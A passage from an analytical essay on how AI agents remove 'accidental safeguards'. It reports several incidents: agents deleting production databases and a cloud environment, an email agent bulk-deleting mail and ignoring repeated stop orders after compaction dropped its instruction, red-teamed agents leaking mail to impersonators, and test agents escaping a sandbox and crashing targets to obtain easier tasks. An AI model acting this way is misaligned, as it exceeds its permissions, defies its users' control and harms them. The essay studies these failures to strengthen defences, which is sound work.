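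Replit took longer to protect older apps. In the forum thread *Development Database?*, a user reported that the database behind a live app, which held real customers' data, was suddenly labelled "Development Database". Until 2025, copying an app could also copy its database connection, so both apps and their published versions used the same data. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

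Some users wanted the old arrangement back. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user calls the separation "a little annoying" during active development, and another suggests pointing the live app at the development database. Anyone who follows that advice gives the agent access to live data again without changing any permissions. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can also check an app's stored secrets, where some users keep the password to a database hosted elsewhere. Replit's separation presumably doesn't protect that database, so the agent could use the password to reach it.

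A stronger model can still misidentify the database it is working on. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026. Backups saved only part of the data. The model was several generations newer than the ones Lemkin had used a year earlier.

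### Thirteen hours at Amazon

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a disruption to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending. It lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Financial Times later linked it to Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, the disruption affected parts of mainland China and began when Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Engineers often do this with a broken test system because rebuilding it can be quicker than finding the fault, but it is a much more drastic step on a system that customers are using.

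Amazon blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. A role is a set of permissions that an engineer takes on to do a job, and the agent had the permissions of the engineer using it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the role was broader than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless its user changes that setting. Amazon also says that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, that the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It calls the interruption "brief" but doesn't give a duration.

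The Financial Times' sources put more of the blame on how engineers used the tool. One senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", according to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*. The employee also described a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon says that claim is entirely false.

Amazon's and its employees' explanations of the December event are compatible. The systems accepted the deletion because the role was too broad, and Amazon is right that a person could have made the same change, but it doesn't deny in its statement that Kiro made it. Engineers often hold permissions they never use, and an over-broad role can go unnoticed for years because nobody holding it has a reason to delete a live environment. Engineers' restraint was probably an accidental safeguard at AWS too, though Amazon hasn't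 said how long the role had been too broad or who had used it before.

### Whether review was a rule or a habit

After the disruption, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", which requires a second person to check before anyone gets into a live system. Accounts of the earlier rules don't quite match. The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times, says review was not mandatory before then. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* says that Kiro normally needed two people to sign off its changes, but had its operator's permissions, which allowed more than expected.

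The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is that changes sent through the usual route needed two approvals, but an engineer with the right role could also change production directly. Review would then have been technically enforced on the usual route, but only a habit for direct changes. Amazon hasn't confirmed this, though the word "mandatory" suggests that its engineers could previously get into production without a second person.

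A test for such cases is whether someone could skip the review without a system stopping them. If so, the review depends on people's willingness to ask. Most engineers ask a colleague before deleting something important, because they aren't sure they're right or don't want to take the blame alone if they're wrong. An agent with an engineer's permissions may not ask unless the system requires it. The engineer's approval of the agent's request doesn't replace a colleague's review, because the engineer also gave the agent the job.

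Peer review became an issue again in March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, proposed that senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. An internal document had listed such changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents. Fortune (2026) reported a day later that Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements. The company said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that an engineer in that case had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal wiki.

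In that incident, having a person between the agent and the system did not prevent the error. Long-serving staff often know which wiki pages are out of date and would probably have warned a new engineer who asked them. When an agent answers the question first, the engineer loses that chance to be warned. Such conversations protected against old documentation, though nobody would have listed them as a safeguard. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon has also said publicly that its systems had let the error have a "broader impact than it should have", a problem no reviewer could have corrected by knowing the wiki better.

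### Which protection was missing

The three companies lacked different things:

| | PocketOS | Replit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited credentials | No, a token for domains could delete storage | No, the agent could change live data | No, the role was broader than expected |
| Separate environments | Yes, but the token worked in both | No | Not reported |
| Second person's approval | No | No | Not mandatory for production access |
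| Recovery | Three days | About a day | About 13 hours |

Limited credentials would probably have prevented the losses at PocketOS and Amazon. They would have been little use to Lemkin on their own, because an agent that builds an app has to be able to change its database, and his app had only one. Replit had to create a second database before it could keep the agent out of the first. PocketOS already had separate environments, but the agent found a single token that worked across them.

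Limits on credentials also have to be correct. Crane believed the token only worked for domains, and Amazon expected the role to be narrower than it was. Someone could have caught either mistake by checking what the credential allowed, but apparently nobody did, because neither had caused trouble before. An undo period can help even if nobody has noticed such a mistake. It would have helped PocketOS even with the wrong token, and the rollback did help Lemkin. But it works only for reversible actions, and only if someone finds out in time.

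A second person's approval is the hardest of these measures for a small business to adopt. Amazon has thousands of engineers who can check each other's work, but Lemkin was using an agent to build software without a developer, so no colleague on the project could have recognised a dangerous database command. At a small company, the reviewer may also be the person who asked for the change, and Replit's approval step for publishing depends on that person understanding a warning about database columns.

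## Personal assistants with access to mail and files

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent archived or binned hundreds of emails without asking her.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that connects a language model to messaging apps, memory files and tools on the user's computer. Yue had told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it kept running commands to clear out old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

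### A toy inbox and a real one

Yue had tested this routine on what she called her toy inbox, where it had worked for weeks. She wrote that her real inbox was "too huge" and triggered compaction, which shortens a long conversation so the model can continue. Compaction removed her instruction. According to Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, she called it a rookie mistake and said the earlier success had made her overconfident.

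The small size of the trial inbox was therefore an accidental safeguard, because it never triggered compaction and so this mistake couldn't happen. Trying an agent on unimportant mail is a sensible precaution, since a mistake there does little harm. But weeks of good behaviour in the trial were no evidence of what the agent would do after compaction, just as Ariane 4's flights were no evidence of what would happen at higher velocities.

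The compaction explanation is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes it to her. Two details don't fit it neatly. When she later asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated it. This is weak evidence, since her question had just reminded it of the instruction. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, which were only minutes old, though they may not have reached the model while it was working. Still, later experiments have shown that compaction can cause this kind of failure.

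### How compaction loses an instruction

Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes roughly this process:

1. The harness keeps a history of the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of tool calls. Every email the agent reads makes it longer.
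2. When the history approaches the limit, the harness has a model summarise the older part.
3. The summary replaces the older messages, while recent ones stay word for word.
4. The agent continues from the summary. The full conversation remains on disk, but the model no longer sees it.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated Yue's case with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Their inbox held 460 emails, totaling about 157,000 tokens, and they set compaction to start at 100,000 tokens. The emails averaged 340 tokens each, so the agent could read at most about 290 of them before compaction. A trial with 100 emails would probably never have triggered it.

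They ran 20 sessions up to compaction and continued each one five times. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations, although nobody had approved any deletion. It did so in 37 percent of continuations where the summary omitted the instruction (28 of 75) and 8 percent of those where the summary kept it (2 of 25). These percentages are rough because they depend on only 20 summaries.

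Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of continuations with deletions from 30 to 13. The summaries may explain some of the remaining 13. In one published example, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam, so the agent would have received a task that contradicted the rule.

An instruction is also less likely to survive summarization when the conversation is longer. The summaries that Wang and colleagues measured stayed below 900 tokens whether the conversation had 10,000 tokens or 100,000, so longer conversations were compressed more. In one set of agent conversations, up to about 90 percent of instructions survived at 10,000 tokens. The best open model they tested kept 59 percent at 50,000 tokens and 36 percent at 100,000.

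### Which instructions disappear

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 19 percent of them overall, but 6 percent of those about what to build and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. Yue's instruction was of the second kind. An agent can work out what it is building by rereading its files, but an instruction not to touch something often exists only in the conversation.

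The losses also accumulate, because each summary builds on the last. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing from the first summary and nearly two from the tenth. But among the models that compacted often enough to judge, the two with the largest context windows scored about the same however often they compacted. A company that checks only the finished work could therefore miss the loss of rules.

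Wang and colleagues found that only 17 percent of instructions survived on average, compared with the 81 percent that Salle and colleagues found. Wang's team mostly tested smaller open models, often on long conversations they had stitched together from separate ones, so the 81 percent figure is probably closer to what users of a leading coding agent experience.

Whether an agent keeps following a rule after compaction can depend more on the model that writes the summary than on the model that acts on it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models that never broke a rule while they could see it. After compaction, they broke it in 30 percent of runs overall, with individual models ranging from 0 to 59 percent. GLM-5.1, one of the most reliable, broke the rule in 1 of 15 runs working from its own summary and in 8 of 15 working from one by DeepSeek's model. OpenClaw lets users choose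 a separate model for summaries, so someone who picks a cheaper one could remove a protection without changing the agent's main model or its permissions.

The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule is stored. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, the fixed instructions that the harness preserves. Violations rose by 50 points when a user typed the same rule, and by 45 points when the rule was in a memory entry. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, however, describes OpenClaw's memory file as a safeguard that survives compaction. Both can be right, because OpenClaw keeps that file outside the conversation, while Chen's memory entries were part of the history that the model summarised. Yue's agent edited its memory file only after the deletion.

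OpenClaw now keeps a copy of the user's current request through repeated compactions and checks the quality of its summaries, although the project calls its fallback "deliberately lossy". Wang and colleagues used a small separate model to collect the user's standing instructions and add them to each summary, which preserved more than 90 percent of those instructions.

These measures help an agent keep its instructions, but they don't stop it from deleting mail. By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the user's computer without asking for approval, so the instruction may have been all that protected Yue's inbox. She only wanted suggestions, so the agent needed permission to read her mail but not to change it.

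### Six agents and twenty researchers

Yue's assistant took requests from one person, while *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that took them from many. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, with persistent memory, an email account and access to a shared server on Discord, a chat service. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. It also had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner, and non-owners made the requests in at least nine of the eleven main cases:

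| Case | What people did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Disproportionate response | Asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret | It wiped its own mail setup, but the email stayed on the provider's server |
| Obeying non-owners | Asked for files, commands and emails | The agents agreed to most requests |
| Sensitive information | Asked for the full text of emails | An agent disclosed a Social Security number and bank details |
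| Looping | Told two agents to keep answering each other | They continued for about an hour |
| Denial of service | Sent ten large attachments | The email server stopped working |
| Provider's values | Asked about politically sensitive news | The model's provider cut off the answers |
| Harm to the agent | Made an agent feel guilty about naming a researcher in public | It deleted memories and agreed to leave the server |
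| False identity | Posed as the owner | An agent erased its memory and settings files |
| Knowledge sharing | Had one agent teach another to download papers | They succeeded |
| Corruption | Edited a rulebook that an agent had agreed to follow | It removed people from the Discord server |
| Libel | Posed as the owner and accused someone falsely | An agent emailed the accusation to its contacts |

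"Feel guilty" describes the pressure that the researcher applied, and the study makes no claim about what the agent experienced.

In the first case, the agent had no tool for deleting email because its setup was incomplete. The missing tool accidentally protected the message, which survived in the owner's online mailbox. But it also led the agent to look for another method, and the one it found caused the owner to lose a mail setup that had taken a lot of work to install.

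Shapira and colleagues also describe five attempts that failed wholly or partly. One agent refused to broadcast hidden instructions to other agents, and a request to forge an email's sender failed. Jarvis, one of the Kimi agents, refused to alter stored emails directly, although it shared storage with the mail server and could probably have reached them. Two agents rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and to have been locked out by an impostor. They checked by asking the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. Another agent refused a file request that a second agent had already carried out, then warned the second agent about the person asking.

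The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. It covers only six agents and two models. The researchers chose their attacks, often adjusted them until one worked, and didn't record every failed attempt. Shapira and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate failure rates.

Their setup also went against OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people message an agent, so the results are a poor guide to how safe OpenClaw is for someone who follows that advice. However, an agent that reads its owner's email receives messages from strangers even if nobody else can use its chat channel.

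### One agent, many people giving orders

User separation should have kept the owner's mail private in the study, but a non-owner got around it without breaking into any account:

1. The non-owner told Ash, another Kimi agent, that an email had gone missing and time was running out, then asked for a list of recent messages.
2. Ash retrieved the messages with its own access.
3. The mail system accepted the request, because Ash was entitled to read them.
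4. Ash gave the non-owner a list of 124 emails, and later the text of nine that had nothing to do with that person.

The mail system checked who was making the request, but not for whom. Suppose *P* is everything a person can do with their own accounts, and *A* is everything the agent can do. Someone who can message the agent can then potentially do anything in

P ∪ A

which means anything in either set, except what the agent refuses. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* likewise warns that everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools.

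An assistant's refusals are an unreliable safeguard, because they can depend on how someone phrases a request. An assistant named Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email, but when the same person asked for the whole email, it sent it with the number included.

Separate user accounts are a designed safeguard, but they rely on each account acting for one person. Without an agent, someone who wanted another person's emails would have to ask the owner, who might wonder why. The owner's suspicion and the embarrassment of asking are accidental safeguards that disappear when an agent answers instead, whether it manages one mailbox or searches a whole company's files. The accounts and their permissions stay the same, and the mail server would record only an authorised agent reading mail.

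Recognising the owner is difficult too. One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account number was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash accepted the name, erased its memory and settings files, and gave the researcher administrative access. Much like compaction, the change of channel had removed the earlier warning signs from Ash's view. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not necessarily elsewhere.

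### The confused deputy

Security specialists have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, and they could name a file where the compiler should write debugging information.

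The company let the compiler write files in its own directory so that it could record which language features people used. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had no permission to change the billing file gave its name as the place to write debugging information, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters" and couldn't separate the authority it got from each. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct but "became wrong" when the company added the new permission. Until then, the compiler's lack of access had been an accidental safeguard. The code didn't need to check whether a customer had named the billing file, because the compiler couldn't have overwritten it.

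Hardy solved this by replacing file names with tokens that both identify a file and give permission to write to it. The customer would supply one token for the debugging file, and the compiler would use another for its statistics. A customer without access to the billing file would have no token to supply for that file.

An agent could similarly use the credentials of whoever made the request. Then, if a non-owner asked Ash for the owner's emails, the mail server would refuse. But separating privileges is harder for an agent than for a compiler, because the agent may already have read the owner's mail and could repeat it without contacting the server. Shapira and colleagues add that a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it can't reliably tell a legitimate instruction from a planted one.

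OpenClaw recommends that people who don't trust one another use separate installations with separate credentials, ideally under different operating-system accounts or on different machines. Each agent then can't reveal a mailbox it has never had access to, even if someone persuades it to try. It also can't do some of the work that makes a shared assistant attractive, such as finding a meeting time by reading everyone's calendars.

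## Over-shared office files and AI search

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, searches only what the person asking already has permission to open. In many organisations, people have permission to open far more than anyone intended. For years this did little harm because hardly anyone went looking for the over-shared files.

### How files end up open to everyone

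Organisations that use Microsoft 365 often keep shared documents in SharePoint, which divides them into sites with their own permissions. According to Microsoft, SharePoint's sharing settings default to the most permissive option. Minasyan (2025), writing for Microsoft in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, says that most oversharing inside companies comes from configuration rather than malice. A site may be open to the whole organisation, or a folder's permissions may no longer match those of its site. Someone in a hurry may have shared a file with "everyone except external users", a built-in group of all staff.

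Schafer (2026) notes in *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot* that access granted for a project can remain after the project ends, and that responsibility for shared files shifts as people change roles. Nothing breaks when this happens, so nobody has a reason to check the permissions.

An employee who was allowed to open a confidential file still had to suspect that it existed and then find it. John (2026) writes in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that finding it could take "untold hours", and that the effort alone was often enough to protect the file.

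Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes a fictional company that has a budgeting site with important business information. Most employees don't know about the site. This obscurity is an accidental safeguard, but it is also why the site's owner hasn't set proper permissions.

### What changes when an assistant searches

A salary list could reach the wrong person like this:

1. A payroll clerk saves the list on a site that all 2,000 employees may open.
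2. An employee asks Copilot for help preparing for a pay review.
3. Copilot searches everything the employee may open and finds that the list matches the request.
4. SharePoint checks the employee's permission, which is valid.
5. Copilot uses colleagues' salaries in its answer.

The employee never looked for the list and didn't know it existed. If *n* people may open a file and each has a chance *q* of coming across it in a year, the expected number who find it is

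n × q

Suppose *q*, the chance that a given employee finds the list in a given year, was 1 in 100,000 when people had to browse for it. With 2,000 employees, someone would have found it about once in 50 years. If an assistant raises *q* to 1 in 200, about ten people would find it each year. An administrator who checks the permissions will see the same 2,000 names before and after the assistant is introduced.

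These numbers are invented, and there is little public evidence about the real ones, though such disclosures clearly happen. The TikTok video in the title of John's article is a sketch in which Copilot tells an employee about her own redundancy. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that the company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had it, but gave no count. Berry (2024), in *Restricted SharePoint Search Limits Copilot Results*, an independent analyst's report, also says that some organisations found Copilot returning sensitive information, but does not name them.

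Bargury also argues that the makers of office systems assumed enough friction would deter overly curious people, whereas agents "don't get frustrated or tired". The friction was probably less deliberate than this suggests. The owner of Microsoft's fictional budgeting site, for example, didn't hide it to deter anyone.

### Practical obscurity

American law calls this kind of protection "practical obscurity." A person can keep a privacy interest in public records if the records are hard enough to find. Schulz, in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, credits that 1989 Supreme Court decision with bringing the idea into freedom of information law.

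A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee, a press freedom group, had asked the FBI for Charles Medico's criminal record. A state commission had described his family's company as dominated by organised crime figures. The FBI kept such records, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. Courts and police stations already held much of the same information in public files, so an appeals court considered Medico's privacy interest minimal.

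The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Stevens wrote in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that people share almost every fact about themselves with someone, so privacy depends partly on how far a fact has spread. The government had spent money collecting and indexing these records, which would have been unnecessary if they were freely available. Stevens saw a "vast difference" between what someone might find after a diligent search of courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place.

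The Court then weighed this privacy interest against the purpose of the Freedom of Information Act, which is to show citizens what their government is doing. A private citizen's rap sheet reveals almost nothing about that. The Court therefore ruled that the FBI could refuse all such requests from third parties, not only the one about Medico. The Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called the result a "strikingly broad victory for the Government".

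Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the outcome but not with the blanket rule. He gave the example of a candidate for Congress who had been convicted of tax fraud five years earlier, which voters would have good reason to know about. Similarly, an employee who discovers through Copilot that colleagues earn more for the same work has learned something useful, even if the company would rather have kept it secret.

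The decision explains well why access differs from ease of access, but it applies only partly to office files. The Court was interpreting a statute about what the government must release, and it didn't forbid anyone to search the courthouses. It could keep the information obscure because the compiled file already existed and the FBI could refuse to release it. Copilot compiles its answer when someone asks, and no official decides whether to release it.

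A salary list is also already compiled in a single document, and only its location is obscure. The Court's reasoning applies better to the danger of an assistant combining information from several files. For example, a calendar may show meetings with employment lawyers, a budget may show a smaller team next year, and a memo may announce a hiring freeze. Each could be properly open to all staff, but an assistant that reads all three could work out that redundancies are coming. Similarly, Microsoft says that an agent connected to several systems can have broader combined access than anyone would expect from reviewing each permission separately.

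Courts went through a similar change when they put their records online. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Public Records on the Internet* describes how paper files had been protected in practice because a reader had to visit the courthouse and ask a clerk for them.

### Tools that hide files and tools that lock them

Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks of deploying Copilot. It offers several controls, and they differ mainly in whether they change who may open a file or only what Copilot can find:

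| Control | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Limits company-wide search and Copilot to at most 100 approved sites, plus files the user already works with | All permissions |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Hides chosen sites from company-wide search and Copilot | All permissions |
| Restricted Access Control | Lets only a chosen group open a site, whatever links or permissions others have | Copilot's use of the site for that group |
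| Sensitivity labels with a data loss policy | Stop Copilot from using labelled files in its answers | Copilot's use of files that nobody labelled |

The first two deliberately restore practical obscurity. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* states that people with access can still open the files on a hidden site, and that searches within the site still work. An agent that browses SharePoint through an employee's account, without using Microsoft's search, could presumably reach those files too. For a site with more than 500,000 items, hiding may take over a week to have full effect.

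Until recently, a hidden site's files could still appear in Copilot's answers if the person asking had used them lately. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it was ending this exception.

Microsoft stopped new customers from turning on Restricted SharePoint Search after 31 July 2026 and will shut it down on 31 January 2027. *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) warns that Microsoft won't transfer existing settings to the replacement, Restricted Content Discovery, and that restricted content may become discoverable if administrators do nothing. If the administrator who set up the restriction has left, an organisation could lose it even though its permissions and Copilot stay the same.

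The old tool kept forgotten sites hidden because it hid every site until someone approved it, but the replacement leaves them searchable until someone hides them. An administrator could hide every site and then release them one at a time, but Microsoft warns that overusing the new tool makes answers from search and Copilot less accurate. The old tool was crude, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, notes that Microsoft originally meant it to be temporary.

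Labels can also fail. In February 2026, John reports, Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails marked confidential despite policies meant to prevent this. The emails were in users' own sent and draft folders, so the error by itself didn't show anyone another person's mail.

Microsoft has been making over-shared files easier for administrators to find. Its *New report on Everyone except external users* (2026) announced a list of individual items open to all staff. An earlier report covered only the 100 sites with the most recent sharing of this kind. Microsoft says administrators can also ask an AI agent to find over-shared sites. Quick search can expose a forgotten salary list to employees, but it can also help an administrator find and restrict the file first.

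### How common oversharing is

The available figures come from companies that sell software for managing Microsoft 365. They measure what managers report, not how many files are open to the wrong people.

Syskit surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers in the United States and Britain. Schafer reports that 76 percent said their organisations had deployed or piloted AI tools with access to Microsoft 365 data, and that 43 percent said they had completed a thorough review of permissions first. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, applies the 43 percent only to organisations that had already deployed agents, so it is unclear which group the figure covers. In either case, the figure does not show what the reviews found.

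*Over 75% of Organizations Experience Microsoft 365 Governance Issues* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a ShareGate study in which 77 percent of organisations had Microsoft 365 governance problems, a category much broader than oversharing. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a CoreView survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. The survey measures worry about exposure, which could be high even if few files were exposed.

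A better way to measure over-sharing would be to take a random sample of files, list everyone who can open each one, and ask its owner who should have access. An organisation can do this on its own files with SharePoint's permission reports.

### Whether the old permissions are to blame

Copilot's defenders usually blame permissions, as in Petri's article *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*. Directions on Microsoft (2025) says the same risks affect ordinary company search and Copilot just amplifies them. Syskit's *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot* treats every remedy except proper permissions as a stopgap or a refinement, but even it concedes that before Copilot, people needed to know what to search for.

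The defence is right that Copilot would not show the salary list to other staff if only payroll staff could open it, and that a determined employee could have found it without Copilot. But Microsoft shares the blame, because it chose the permissive defaults and then sold an assistant that made them more dangerous. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering". Microsoft has since tightened some of its settings. Microsoft's *We will remove the EEEU sharing permission from root web* (2025) announced the end of all-staff access at the top level of OneDrive, where employees keep their own files, to prevent accidental oversharing.

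The defence also doesn't cover answers that Copilot pieces together from files with correct permissions. In the redundancy example, every permission is correct, so an administrator has nothing to fix.

Even if old permissions are to blame, an organisation that knows they are loose still decides when to deploy AI search, which is when they start to matter. It could fix them all first, but that might take a large company years. Minasyan describes a plan in which organisations extend Copilot to all their staff while still fixing permissions. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* (2026) instead recommends starting with a few users, hiding any site that might be sensitive, and opening sites as the need becomes clear.

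Starting with tight limits seems wiser, because an administrator can reveal a hidden site later but can't undo the exposure once employees have seen a salary list. The drawback is worse answers in the first months. Microsoft has moved in this direction too. *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026) puts temporary protections on high-risk sites ahead of the permanent repair of permissions.

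A small pilot may not reveal the problem. Minasyan's plan begins with an optional trial on up to 100 popular, low-risk sites, and Microsoft's default weekly risk assessment covers the 100 most active ones. Many people use those sites, so someone has probably noticed any wrong permissions. The forgotten budgeting site is in neither group. Success on popular sites is weak evidence about the rest, just as success in Summer Yue's trial inbox was weak evidence about her real one.

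SharePoint's full permission report covers about a million sites, including forgotten ones, but someone has to run it and act on it. A simpler check is to ask Copilot about salaries from an ordinary employee's account, as Microsoft 365 for IT Pros does in an illustration. If Copilot returns salary figures, the organisation isn't ready to use it. Even if it returns none, other employees may still be able to find them, because their accounts can open different files.

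## What the cases share and where they differ

A salary list on an open SharePoint site and an old German wiki have little in common, except that misusing either used to take more effort than most people would make. In other cases the protection came from a permission the program lacked or a model that quit early. Seven kinds cover most of them:

| Kind | What it prevented | What removed it | Case |
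|---|---|---|---|
| Missing access | A compiler overwriting the billing records | New permission to write in the same directory | Tymshare |
| Separation | Test agents sharing discoveries | A note that one agent left on a shared server | OpenAI's package server |
| Slowness and limits | Anyone flooding a wiki with posts | Agents that wrote 13,400 posts in six weeks | DSEwiki |
| Obscurity | Staff finding confidential files they were allowed to open | AI search | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
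| Model weakness | Escape through a hole in a sandbox | A model built to work alone for very long periods | OpenAI's NanoGPT task |
| Human habits | Instant deletion of storage through an API | An agent that wrote the request itself | PocketOS |
| Small scale | Loss of an instruction during a long task | A much larger inbox | Summer Yue's assistant |

Failures that predate AI agents also fit the pattern. Slow typing may have protected patients from the Therac-25, and Ariane 4's gentler acceleration kept a number small enough for its software to handle. The clearest example of missing access acting as a safeguard also involves an ordinary program, because many of the AI agents had more access than they needed from the start.

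Anthropic's research model had a working target, so it had no reason to look elsewhere. The table omits this protection because it doesn't block anything.

### Three ways to lose the protection

An accidental safeguard can disappear in three ways: through wider privileges, through greater capability, or through more agents or more speed.

Wider privileges removed the protection at Tymshare and when Yue moved her assistant from a trial inbox to her real one. At PocketOS, the agent widened its own privileges by finding a token. When a person grants the access, a company can identify who made the change and when, so it can review and reverse it. It is harder to predict what else the access allows. Stix and colleagues recommend considering every action that a new resource could enable. Tymshare's engineers apparently considered only the action they wanted.

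Making an agent more capable doesn't change its permissions, but it does affect people who had no part in the upgrade. A company that installs a more persistent model can at least test it on its own systems, while the owner of a small website doesn't know that the agents visiting the site have changed.

Adding more agents can cause new harm even if each one has the same model and privileges. METR found that the agents on OpenAI's message board reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some volunteered to crash their own target programs to see whether the server would then load an easier version. If the experiment didn't work, the agent that tried it would almost certainly fail its task. That risk would normally discourage an agent working alone, but in a group the others would still learn something from the failure.

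Large numbers of agents can also cause trouble without cooperating. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software engineering agents, a participant described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents. The sub-agents filled their context windows, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the results of the compaction experiments on long conversations.

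Speed has a similar effect. Copilot could find a salary list without a new permission because it could search in seconds what would have taken an employee days.

Replit's case fits none of the three. The agent, its privileges and its speed stayed the same while Jason Lemkin's team filled the database with real records. A company that reviews only changes to its agents would miss a change like this in the data they work on. Small changes can also combine. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from "several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks", each of which may look harmless to the person making it.

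### Why the loss is silent

An administrator who widens an agent's access or installs a better model usually has permission to do so, so there is no violation to report. An alarm doesn't help either, because someone has to configure it to detect a specific problem, and nobody had recorded that a slow interface was protecting the customer database.

People also notice the inconvenience an obstacle causes more easily than the harm it prevents, because everyone who uses a slow system can complain about it, while the prevented harm never appears in any record. A participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* said that teams recognise the danger of dropping safeguards, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed".

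*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) measured this imbalance in agents that rewrite the instructions in their own harness and keep a change if an automated check shows better results on a batch of tasks. In one environment, the agent's notes contained login details for several apps, including some that belonged to other users. The agent had four written rules on how to avoid using the wrong ones.

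With the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of two rules was enough protection by itself. Deleting a rule led to new misuse in 1.6 percent of runs when an adequate rule remained, and in 42 percent when no adequate protection remained. When an adequate rule remained, a safety check on four risky tasks would have detected the deletion about 6 percent of the time.

In a simulated operations job, more thorough performance testing led to the loss of more safeguards. One rule required the agent to ask an item's owner before deleting it. The researchers made some owners stay silent, so following the rule left some tasks unfinished. All six sets of instructions kept their protection when each test had 20 tasks, but all six lost it when each test had 40. The larger test could detect that the agent finished more work without the rule, but it still gave almost no information about the harm the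 rule had been preventing.

The researchers planted most of these deletions themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often companies lose safeguards this way. The rules were also designed as safeguards, and their purpose was written in plain words. An accidental safeguard is probably easier to lose, because an engineer who removes a delay finds no sentence explaining what the delay prevents.

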